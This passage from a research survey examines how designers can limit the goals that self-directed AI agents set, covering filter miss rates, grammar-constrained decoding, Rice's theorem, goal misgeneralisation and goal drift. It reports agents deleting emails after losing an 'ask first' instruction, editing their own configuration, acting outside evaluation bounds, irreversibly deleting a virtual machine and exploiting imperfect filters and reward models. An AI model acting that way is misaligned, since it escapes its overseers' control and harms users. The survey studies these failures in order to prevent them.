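The evidence is strongest for Little-Zoo and Crafter, where the agent and the world stayed the same. It is weakest for the experiment by Nachkov and colleagues, which had no systematic comparison. None of these studies showed an agent running out of goals it could express. The goal space still matters, because the first limit can change during training. Once MAGELLAN's agent succeeds on at least 90% of every category in Little-Zoo, a better selector can improve results only a little, and the fixed set of goals becomes more important.

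### Counting outcomes

These comparisons depend on how researchers count goals. Counting descriptions can make an agent look more versatile than it is, because different descriptions can refer to the same goal. In one version of the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues added tasks with different names but the same condition for success, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood".

Suppose an agent on the board sets itself 100 goals. It writes "put red next to green" 40 times, "put green beside red" 40 times and "put blue in the top row" 20 times. The entropy formula, applied to the wording, gives the equivalent of 2.9 goals. But the first two wordings describe the same outcome, and counting them as one goal reduces the figure to 1.6.

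To find such duplicates, researchers could run every goal's scoring function on the same large collection of trajectories and treat two goals as the same if their functions accept exactly the same trajectories. They could then count only the goals that the agent reaches reliably, according to a check that the agent didn't write. The independent check matters because agents can misjudge their own success. On the island, one agent celebrated 50 cycles of juggling, then found that it had recaptured the cube too quickly for any cycle to count as a real catch. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

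This method can separate two goals only if the collection includes a trajectory that satisfies one but not the other. If blue never reaches the top row in any trajectory without red moving first, the method can't tell "blue in the top row" apart from "blue in the top row after red has moved". The trajectories should therefore come from many agents, including some that act at random. Reporting the goals an agent proposed separately from those it reached would also help distinguish agents that propose a narrow range of goals from agents that lack the skill to reach them.

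Counting outcomes still doesn't exclude trivial goals. Collecting two pieces of wood and collecting three are different outcomes, so an agent could add to the list just by collecting more wood. A stricter count would include a goal only if an agent that had mastered the earlier ones still needed practice to reach it. Most new arrangements of silverware would then not be counted. But the count would also depend on the agent, because one that learns general skills quickly would soon need no practice for most new goals.

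## Can a limit on the goal space be enforced?

A designer who wants to keep some goals out of an agent's goal space can limit the form of the goals or their meaning. A limit on form restricts how the agent writes its goals, for example by allowing only sentences built from a fixed list of words, or only programs that import nothing. A limit on meaning restricts which outcomes would satisfy a goal. A computer can check form by inspecting the goal itself, but to check meaning it also has to work out what those outcomes are.

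Suppose the designer of an agent on the ten-by-ten board doesn't want it to aim to make the red block touch the blue one. They touch in 35,280 of the 970,200 arrangements, or 3.6%. A limit on form might remove the phrase "red touches blue" from the agent's vocabulary. A limit on meaning would rule out any goal that at least one of those 35,280 arrangements would satisfy, however the agent words it.

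### Target states and predicates

If each goal is one exact arrangement, the two limits are the same. A short program between the sampler and the policy can find the red and blue cells in each proposed target and reject it if those cells share an edge. This check is always correct, and it leaves 934,920 goals.

Checking only the target is not enough if the scoring function allows a tolerance. Suppose the agent succeeds if each block ends up within one cell of its target. A target with red in column 3 and blue in column 5 of the same row passes the check, but the agent also earns its reward if red stops in column 4, touching blue. The code would have to examine every arrangement that the scoring function accepts.

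Hindsight relabelling can also create goals that the sampler would never propose. If the agent pushes red against blue by accident, relabelling can turn that arrangement into a practice goal. The designer therefore needs a second check at the relabelling step.

The designer might delete the predicate "red and blue share an edge" and keep the other two touching predicates. The agent could then neither require nor forbid red touching blue. For example, 34,312 arrangements satisfy the goal "red touches green, and green doesn't touch blue", and red touches blue in 968 of them.

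A richer vocabulary can let the agent express the deleted goal again. If the agent has predicates for each block's row and column, it can ask for red in row 4, column 4 and blue in row 4, column 5. There are 360 such pairs of neighbouring cells, and the agent could join them all with "or" to write exactly the goal that was deleted. A cap on formula length, like XLand's, might block the full list but still allow a single pair.

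A check on meaning avoids this, because a computer can run any goal about the final state on all 970,200 arrangements. The designer has to decide what to do with goals that accept both permitted and forbidden outcomes. The three touching predicates give 128 goals. A strict rule, which rejects every goal that accepts any arrangement with red touching blue, leaves 16. A lenient rule, which rejects a goal only if red touches blue in every arrangement it accepts, leaves 121. The system could also add "and red doesn't touch blue" to every goal. This gives the same 16 goals as the strict rule, but the agent gets a usable goal each time instead of a rejection.

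### A threshold on codes

When goals are codes in a learned embedding, a check can require each code to lie in a permitted region or to have a minimum probability density under the agent's model of past experience. This check can be computed exactly, but the designer wants to limit scenes, and codes don't correspond to scenes reliably.

A limit on goals may be hard to enforce when the goals are compressed pictures, as they are in the robot system RIG. RIG retrains its encoder during learning, so a region of the goal space that used to mean "puck on the left" may come to mean something else. The encoder can also leave out small objects, so a clear table and a table with a glass about to fall may have the same code.

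A density threshold can also fail because generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on, as Nalisnick and co-workers reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) recounts that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The effect is especially common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. The 2018 paper showed that, for one class of model, the effect would persist whatever parameter values training produced.

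Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical draw from it. Suppose a code has 64 dimensions and follows a standard bell curve in each. The density is highest where all 64 numbers are zero, but a typical draw lies about 8 units from there. The all-zero code is roughly 80 trillion times denser than a typical one, so it passes any density threshold that a typical code passes. But it might decode into a blurred average of many scenes, which no robot could reproduce.

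*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical, so that an unusually high value also counts against it. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases, and it would also reject the all-zero code.

Many attempted repairs have not solved the problem. *Resultant* (2024) calls it unresolved and lists competing explanations, including that some models learn local correlations between pixels rather than what an image shows. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists corrections that use likelihood ratios or the complexity of the image, but still describes likelihood as having limited reliability. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts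 each input before scoring it, more strongly if it differs from a bank of familiar examples. In standard tests, familiar images then score higher than unfamiliar ones again. However, the method still works when the model receives meaningless noise in place of the original image, which suggests that its success comes mostly from the comparison with the bank.

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would be the wrong test for many limits. It would let a robot that has often knocked a glass off the table choose broken glass as a goal, and it would reject a goal that nobody objects to if that goal were new enough. A density threshold also works against methods such as Skew-Fit, which favour rare images in order to explore.

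### Grammars for sentences

Grammar-constrained decoding limits a sentence's form while a language model writes it. The model writes in short pieces called tokens, choosing each from a probability distribution. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a parser tracks the text and masks every token that would provably lead to text outside the grammar.

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, describe one version of the rule. If L is the set of permitted sentences, then

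∂_c(L) = { w : cw ∈ L }

is the set of endings w that complete a permitted sentence beginning with c. The model may write c only if this set isn't empty. Suppose the grammar allows "put the red block in the top row" and three variants, with green for red or bottom for top. After "put the", the word "blue" leaves no possible ending. The model can't write it, even if it gave that word a probability of 99%.

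This guarantee applies to the wording of every sentence the model writes, but not to what the sentence refers to. If the designer later adds "every block" or "the other block" to the grammar, the agent can refer to the blue block without naming it.

Masking can also change which permitted goals the agent proposes. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) points out that masking only checks whether the text is valid so far, which can steer the model into valid but poor sentences. Suppose a model starts 90% of its goals with "move" and 10% with "push". After "move" it writes "the blue block" 99% of the time and "the red block" 1%, while after "push" it always writes "the red block". If the grammar forbids blue, masking produces "move the red block" 90% of the time. Without the mask, only about 8% of the permitted sentences the model writes begin with "move". An agent that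 relies on masking would therefore practise a different mix of goals from the one its generator favours.

*GrammarRL* (2026) addresses the loss of quality by training the model to work within its grammar. The method scored 9.8 points higher on average than simple masking.

A system can also let the model write freely and check each sentence afterwards. *Text2Model* (2026) uses this approach partly because providers of closed models often don't expose the token probabilities that masking needs. In the example with the red and blue blocks, discarding invalid sentences and trying again would preserve the relative probabilities the model gives to permitted goals, but it would take about nine attempts to get each permitted goal.

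*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) argues that checking actions after an agent generates them is inherently fragile, because the designer has to anticipate every violation. It proposes giving unsafe actions zero probability from the start. However, this requires an exact definition of the safe actions. The fragility comes from listing forbidden actions instead of allowed ones, since a designer with an exact definition can apply it before or after generation with the same guarantee.

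Where the limit is stored matters more. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe an incident with OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the agent condensed its earlier context, lost that instruction and began deleting emails. In another reported case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. An agent can lose or change a limit kept in its prompt or in a file it can edit, but not one enforced by a parser that runs outside it.

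### Filters that make mistakes

To limit what sentences mean, designers usually use a classifier or a second language model to accept or reject each proposed goal. Such a filter can recognise that "the other block" means the blue one, but it will sometimes be wrong. LMA3's judge accepted 9% of failures, even though assessing what an agent has already done is easier than assessing a proposed goal.

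Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals, of which 2% are out of bounds, and the filter misses 1% of those. The number that get through is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.

If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of permitted goals, the agent loses 98 of its 9,800 acceptable proposals.

Two misses may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an untidy board, but if a single miss would be serious, the filter has to be much better. For a 99% chance of no misses among the 200 forbidden proposals, its miss rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 60,000 forbidden goals without a single miss. If an agent keeps proposing forbidden goals indefinitely, even occasionally, one will eventually get past any filter with a fixed miss rate above zero.

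The calculation also assumes that the generator doesn't respond to the filter. Suppose the generator earns a reward for each new goal that the filter accepts. It is then rewarded for the two misses, and training makes similar proposals more likely. If it next writes 1,000 forbidden variations on those two goals, and they share whatever misled the filter, the filter might miss half of them and let 500 through, even though it hasn't changed and would still miss only 1% of the original kinds of forbidden proposal.

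Rewarding novelty can also draw the goal generator toward blocked goals. If the system measures novelty against the goals that the agent has already practised, a blocked goal stays as novel as when it was first proposed, while permitted goals become familiar. The designer can prevent this by recording blocked proposals as well, but the generator would still earn rewards for any forbidden goals that the filter missed. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar warning about training a generator against OMNI's filter for interesting tasks.

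If two filters each miss 1% of disallowed goals and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1 in 10,000, but two copies of the same language model may miss the same goals.

### What a checked program can still reward

Goals written as code can go through several standard checks.

| Check | What it guarantees | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and type checks | The program is valid code and returns a number | A program that rewards red for touching blue |
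| Import allow-list | The program loads only approved modules | Anything it can do with built-in functions and the data it receives |
| Time limit | Scoring stops after, say, one second | A forbidden goal that is quick to score |
| Sandbox | The program can't reach files or networks outside its enclosure | Any score that it returns to the agent |

These checks protect the computer from the scoring function. A sandbox stops the function from deleting files as it runs, but not from giving a high score to an agent that deletes files. Preventing that requires a limit on the goal's meaning, or separate restrictions on the agent.

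*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) shows how much such checks restrict a recent system. The system maintains a population of Python reward functions and trains a policy on each. One language model, the planner, receives every policy's score on every reward and suggests new directions. Another, the mutator, writes the code. For a simulated running robot, the planner suggested a "high-speed coordinated backward gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards.

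Habitats checks each new function's syntax and runs it in a sandbox. If the function fails, the mutator gets up to three more attempts. The rule on imports is an instruction in the mutator's prompt to use only standard Python libraries, such as the one for mathematics. Those libraries also include modules for deleting files and opening network connections, so a program could follow the rule and still attempt either, and the sandbox has to protect against both.

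After training, a reward function is kept only if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than every other policy in the population and beats random actions. Passing this test shows that the agent can learn the goal, but not that anyone would approve of it. The experiments ran only in simulation. For real-world use, Bolouri and colleagues call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and undo its changes. Absolute Zero's restrictions on programs likewise control how code runs.

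Some checks do reach part of a program's meaning. *ChopChop* (2025) gives a formal account of decoding under conditions on a program's structure, beyond the grammar of its text. Maghera and colleagues go further with C programs. If a model has begun to write

```
*x = 16 / num;
```

without first establishing that num isn't zero, their system can refuse to let it continue. It translates the unfinished program into logical constraints and passes them to an automatic solver. When the solver can't decide, the system can reject the token to be safe, or let the model continue and check the result later. This works for properties such as division by zero, which one can define exactly for any C program. "Rewards something harmful" has no such definition.

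### Rice's theorem and small languages

Checking what arbitrary code does also has a mathematical limit. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No algorithm can determine, for every goal program, whether it ever rewards red for touching blue. Suppose a perfect checker could. Someone could then take any other program P and write a goal that runs P to the end and then rewards red for touching blue. This goal gives the reward only if P stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

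Enforcement is still possible. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer, but a designer can use one that is never wrong and sometimes returns "uncertain", then reject every goal that gets this result. No forbidden goal would pass, but the agent would lose some harmless ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an import.

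It also does not apply to a small language in which every program stops and every trajectory comes from a finite set. A checker could in principle run each goal in such a language on every trajectory. For goals about the final arrangement, this takes 970,200 runs, or about 16 minutes at a millisecond each. Goals about the route would have to be checked on about 4 × 10^30 ten-move trajectories, which would take more than 100 trillion years at a billion a second. Putting a time limit on Python programs likewise makes the check possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

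A small language can also make the check fast. The goal "red moved exactly twice before blue first moved" needs a state machine with only five states. To find out whether an agent could earn this reward after letting red touch blue at some point, a checker only has to track the machine's state, the arrangement of the blocks and whether the two have touched. That makes

5 × 970,200 × 2 = 9,702,000

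combinations at each of the ten steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. The checker never has to list the trajectories, because it can treat two trajectories as the same once they reach the same combination.

Making goals easier to check limits what they can express. Davidson and colleagues built a language for the games that people invented in a simulated bedroom. Its fixed set of predicates and time expressions makes its programs easier to analyse than Python, but it can't express a relation outside that vocabulary. A designer who wants an exact check on every goal has to accept a closed goal space or extend the checker whenever the agent adds a new concept.

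### Creativity and control

Researchers raised these difficulties before language models became common goal generators. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that one of the larger challenges in making open-ended search safe is that designers influence the result so indirectly, and compares the designer to the regulator of an economy. The paper distinguishes between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and the incentives that a resulting agent in effect follows. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives are usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but in open-ended search they are often a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful.

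Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence from living things. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads people released in Australia damaged its wildlife and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and don't claim to know whether creativity and control can be reconciled.

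They also question whether tight control is always desirable. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet humans came to value justice, love and creativity for their own sake. On this view, an agent that outgrows its original incentives might improve on them. But people judge evolution's results by values that evolution helped to produce, so the example gives little reason to expect that a different search would diverge in a way people like.

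Sheth and colleagues concentrate on time. They define the risk of a future artifact A as R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], where h is the harm it does and M_t is what an observer has learned by time t. A safety certificate fails if, for some acceptable level of risk ε and times t < t′ < t*,

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

The formula means that an earlier product is safe enough and a later one isn't, so testing the first doesn't show that the second is safe. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the formula describes a danger the observer could already foresee. A later goal that the observer wrongly believes to be safe is the harder case.

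The argument applies well to filters trained on examples of past goals, because a new kind of goal may be unlike any of those examples. It applies less well to exact checks. If a checker has shown that no formula in a fixed language can accept red touching blue, that result holds however many new goals the agent sets, unless the language, the board or the designer's idea of what to forbid changes.

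Sheth and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. The effect depends on whether the list of safe behaviour can grow. Suppose the red and blue blocks start in opposite corners of the board, and each new target may differ from an accepted one only by moving one block by one cell. If every accepted target joins the list, the agent can bring red into contact with blue in 17 steps, all permitted by the rule. If the list stays fixed, the agent can't drift like this, but its goal space is closed. The same applies to their proposal to limit how much complexity each new product may add.

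Some critics suggest that groups of agents may regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting isn't evidence of long-term safety. They accept another argument, that open-ended methods make AI more robust by finding its weaknesses, but note that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. The most sceptical critics hold that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes them useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that early safety research can prevent both harm and overregulation. This is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the constraints would work.

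Some proponents of open-endedness also support such research. Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, and they describe solving its safety problems as a minimum specification for any system worth building.

### Tests of goal filters

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this in 2020, called selective discovery. A search has to find good solutions in a list of desirable categories without ever producing a high-scoring one in a forbidden category. In a simpler version, it has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. By this standard, even the two misses in 10,000 proposals would count as failure.

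No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many forbidden goals a filter misses when an agent proposes its own goals. The closest experiments are on other parts of the learning loop.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. In their benchmark of 525 tasks, agents first received both malicious and harmless requests, then only harmless ones in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method stored unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into the new session. A safeguard on the stored skills reduced how often agents retrieved unsafe ones from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness during learning. Despite this large improvement, a filter that left harm in 4% of cases would not meet the standard of selective discovery. The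 malicious requests also came from the benchmark, not from the agents' own goals.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes closer to self-set goals by testing SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on a curriculum of tasks it generates itself. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), the agent's rate of completing unsafe tasks on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this training. The study compared the agent before and after training, so it doesn't show whether filtering the tasks would have prevented the increase. The survey treats as an open question whether any self-improving loop can preserve a safety property when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

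A small world would be a good place to start testing, because an exact check could count every mistake. Researchers could have a language model propose goals for the three blocks, use a second model to filter out any that can be met with red touching blue, and compare the filter's decisions with a full enumeration. Running the experiment with and without a reward for novelty would show whether the first model learns to find prohibited goals that the filter misses.

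## Does a limit on goals also limit what the agent does?

Even if a filter works perfectly and the agent sets only goals the designer permits, the red block on the board may still end up touching the blue one. A goal determines which outcomes earn a reward, but what the agent does also depends on the route it takes, the state of the board after earlier goals, the subgoals it invents, the outcomes its scoring function accepts, and what its policy actually learned in training.

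### Ends and means

Suppose the target arrangement has a red block in the top left corner, a blue block in the bottom right and a green block in the middle. The agent can put each block straight into place, or it can first put red beside blue and separate them later. Both trajectories end in the same arrangement and score 1. Discounting later rewards favours the shorter trajectory, but sometimes that is the objectionable one, as when a robot arm saves time by sweeping a glass off the table. A goal program that scores the whole trajectory can rule out contact along the way, but only if its author anticipated the need to do so.

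*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this gap in language-model agents on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has one check for the outcome and another for the changes the user authorised. If W(τ) is the set of changes the agent makes in trajectory τ, and A is the authorised set, the unauthorised changes are

W(τ) \ A,

or everything in W(τ) that isn't in A. For example, an agent that has to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

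Eleven models attempted every task once. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any change counted as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%, which is the fairer estimate of how often an agent reaches a clear goal by the wrong means. Gemini 3 Flash met the goal most often, in 95.5% of its runs, but made unauthorised changes in 12.4%, while GPT-5.4 met it in 88.1% and made them in 7.5%.

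Unauthorised changes aren't always harmful, but inspecting the result may not reveal the ones that are. *AgentS4D* (2026) examined agents at several stages of their work and identified 4,461 unsafe runs. In 818 of these, the delivered result showed no sign of the problem, and in 810 of those 818 the agent completed the task. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents assigned a bounded evaluation task acted outside its bounds while trying to solve it. These agents used unintended means to pursue an assigned goal rather than setting their own.

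### Two permitted goals in a row

Suppose the designer uses the lenient filter, which rejects a goal only if red touches blue in every arrangement that satisfies it. "Red in row 4, column 4" passes, since red touches blue in only 392 of the 9,702 arrangements that satisfy it. "Blue in row 4, column 5" passes for the same reason. If the agent pursues one and then the other, moving a single block each time, red ends up touching blue even though neither goal mentions contact.

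This can happen only if the board stays as the agent left it between goals. The basic autotelic loop resets the environment before each episode, but a household robot or an agent with access to someone's files works in a world where the effects of pursuing earlier goals remain.

If each goal is checked separately against a list, no list can allow every safe pair of goals and no unsafe ones. Adding the goals "red in row 7, column 7" and "blue in row 7, column 8" to the example shows why. Red in row 4 is safe with blue in row 7, and red in row 7 is safe with blue in row 4, so all four goals must be on the list. But then the list also allows the unsafe pair, red and blue both in row 4. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses an argument of this form to prove that the safety of each agent alone doesn't guarantee the safety of the group. It adds that most of its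 results about dangerous programs that run in pieces also apply to a single agent.

A designer can still be safe by being stricter than necessary. The strict rule rejects all four of these goals, because each accepts some arrangement in which red touches blue. But the rule doesn't help with limits on totals. If the designer wants red moved at most ten times a day and each permitted goal takes two moves of red, the sixth goal that day breaks the limit.

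A designer can find the bad pairs on the board by listing them, but the wider world has too many combinations to list. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a report from a meeting on openness and safety in AI, gives the example of making a drug, where each step may be harmless but the whole sequence illegal.

### Subgoals that nobody listed

A designer can fix the list of top-level goals and still let the agent learn its own subgoals. Hierarchical agents have worked this way for years. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a network called the Manager sets a direction in a learned latent space, and a second network, the Worker, receives a reward for moving in that direction.

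Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used readable subgoals instead. Their system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a target location. Every few steps, a higher-level policy chooses a desired change g in the robot's position and posture. The lower-level policy then earns

r = −‖s + g − s′‖,

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. If the robot stands at 2 metres and the subgoal is to move 3 metres forward, reaching 4 metres earns −1 and reaching 5 earns 0. In one task, the robot learned to push a block out of its way to get to the target. The task's reward depended only on approaching the target, so a check on that goal would not have mentioned the block.

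The same subgoal can also produce different behaviour as the lower-level policy learns. Nachum and colleagues had to correct for this when they reused old experience. For each old episode, they compared ten candidate subgoals and relabelled the episode with the one most likely to make the current lower-level policy repeat the recorded actions. A safety check on a subgoal has a similar problem, because the robot's response to that subgoal may have changed since the check.

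One remedy is to check subgoals in the same way as goals. HIRO's subgoals are positions, so a program could compare them with a list of forbidden regions. FeUdal Networks' subgoals are directions in a latent space, which are much harder to check. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a component that some planning agents already use to reject bad intermediate targets. This component judges whether the agent can reach a target, so it could accept a forbidden target that is reachable.

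### The same label with a different meaning

When the agent learns its scoring function, what counts as reaching a goal can change while the goal's wording stays the same, so a filter that checks only the wording won't detect the change. Suppose a classifier scores "red in the top left corner" on a 10-by-10 grid and is retrained every week on the attempts it has accepted. If each round makes it accept positions one cell farther right and down, it accepts 1 cell at first, 4 after one week, 25 after four weeks and all 100 after nine weeks.

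A fixed scoring function can also fail, because training leads the policy towards whatever the function wrongly rewards. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained small reward models to imitate an expert model's judgements. A version that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round, because the policy began to exploit the reward model instead of doing what the expert would have rated highly. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

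Freezing the scoring function prevents the first problem but not the second. To detect both, a designer could keep a set of labelled trajectories that the agent never trains on, add recent attempts labelled by people, and test the function on them after each round.

### CoinRun

An agent can learn to pursue something else even when its goal and score are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. This differs from incompetence, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

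Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

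The agent had apparently learned to move right. To test this, the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. However, its value network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them.

Success rates can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, often because the coin was in its way. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

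More varied training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) had some success choosing training levels automatically, favouring those where the agent's score was furthest below the best possible.

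The CoinRun agent didn't choose its goals or receive a goal as an input, but a goal-conditioned policy can have the same flaw. If red is the leftmost block in every practice scene, an agent with the goal "move red" may learn to move the leftmost block. It will succeed every time, so a sampler based on learning progress will soon stop selecting the goal. The mistake will remain until red appears somewhere else.

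*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other situation. If training can produce any capable agent that does best in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

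### Language-model agents

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies a related failure, in which a model's objective shifts during a long task without further training. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio and were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, while news and emails pushed them the other way. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal when it is under this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced drift in all of them, and in the hardest setting the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

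Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when other models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In another test, the researchers changed the instruction from profits to emissions after 15 steps, and two models carried on maximising profits.

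The second result matters for agents that set their own goals and keep a record of what they did. When such an agent sets a new goal, it still has the record of its work on the old ones, and it may follow that record instead of the new goal. This is an inference, because Menon and colleagues assigned the models' goals.

An agent can also be drawn to something that only looks like a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a square on a grid. In 17% of runs, the model picked up a key even though there was no door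 to open, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. It still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, so the key distracted it but did not replace its goal.

It is still difficult to detect when an agent is pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. One approach scores each step of the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately, and doesn't show that the approach can detect an agent whose individual steps look fine but serve the wrong objective.

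### What a closed goal space still limits

A closed goal space can still be useful because it limits which goals the agent practises and earns rewards for, and practice affects what an agent later does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes, then tested them with 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple model that gave each object a score correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history alone.

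Their results support limiting goals early. Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so deleting a goal from the list later may not remove its influence. Which features an agent will learn to value is harder to predict. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

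A short list of goals is also easier to inspect. A person can read all 128 goals that the three touching predicates allow, and an observer can compare the agent's behaviour with a log of the goal it was pursuing. If the logged goal is "red touches green" and the agent keeps moving blue, the observer can tell that something has gone wrong, whereas without a stated goal the same moves could pass for exploration.

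Restricting practice to certain goals limits an agent's abilities less than it seems to, because skills carry over to other goals. An agent that has learned to put any block in any cell can put red next to blue, even if it has never had that goal. A language model also keeps abilities from its earlier training, whatever goals are listed for the current task. A closed goal space therefore makes an agent less likely to work deliberately towards an excluded outcome, but protects much less against accidents and shortcuts.

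### Limits on actions, resources and side effects

Each gap calls for a different additional limit.

| Gap | Additional limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted means | Permissions for actions, and a penalty for side effects | Harm from permitted actions, or effects that the penalty doesn't measure |
| Permitted goals in sequence | Checks on the accumulated state, and budgets that don't reset with each goal | Harmful combinations within the budget |
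| Learned subgoals | The same checks on subgoals as on goals | Subgoals that a checker can't interpret |
| A changing scoring function | A frozen function, or regular tests on labelled trajectories | Errors that the tests don't cover |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Varied practice scenes, and permissions for actions | Situations that practice didn't include |

Permissions for actions apply whatever goal the agent is pursuing. If the software that moves the blocks rejects any move that would bring red into contact with blue, it prevents contact whether the move came from a shortcut, a subgoal or a misgeneralised policy. But such rules can also block useful work. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine during an ordinary task on Microsoft's cloud service. Banning deletion would have prevented this but also ruled out tasks that require it, so the paper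 suggests looking for safeguards that leave such actions available, such as involving a person.

A budget for money, time or the number of changes limits what an agent can do through a sequence of permitted goals, but only if it covers the whole sequence. An agent that gets a new budget with every goal can exceed any total by setting more goals.

Designers can't list every side effect, so some methods penalise change in general. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives the usual form of the reward,

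r − β · d(s, s′),

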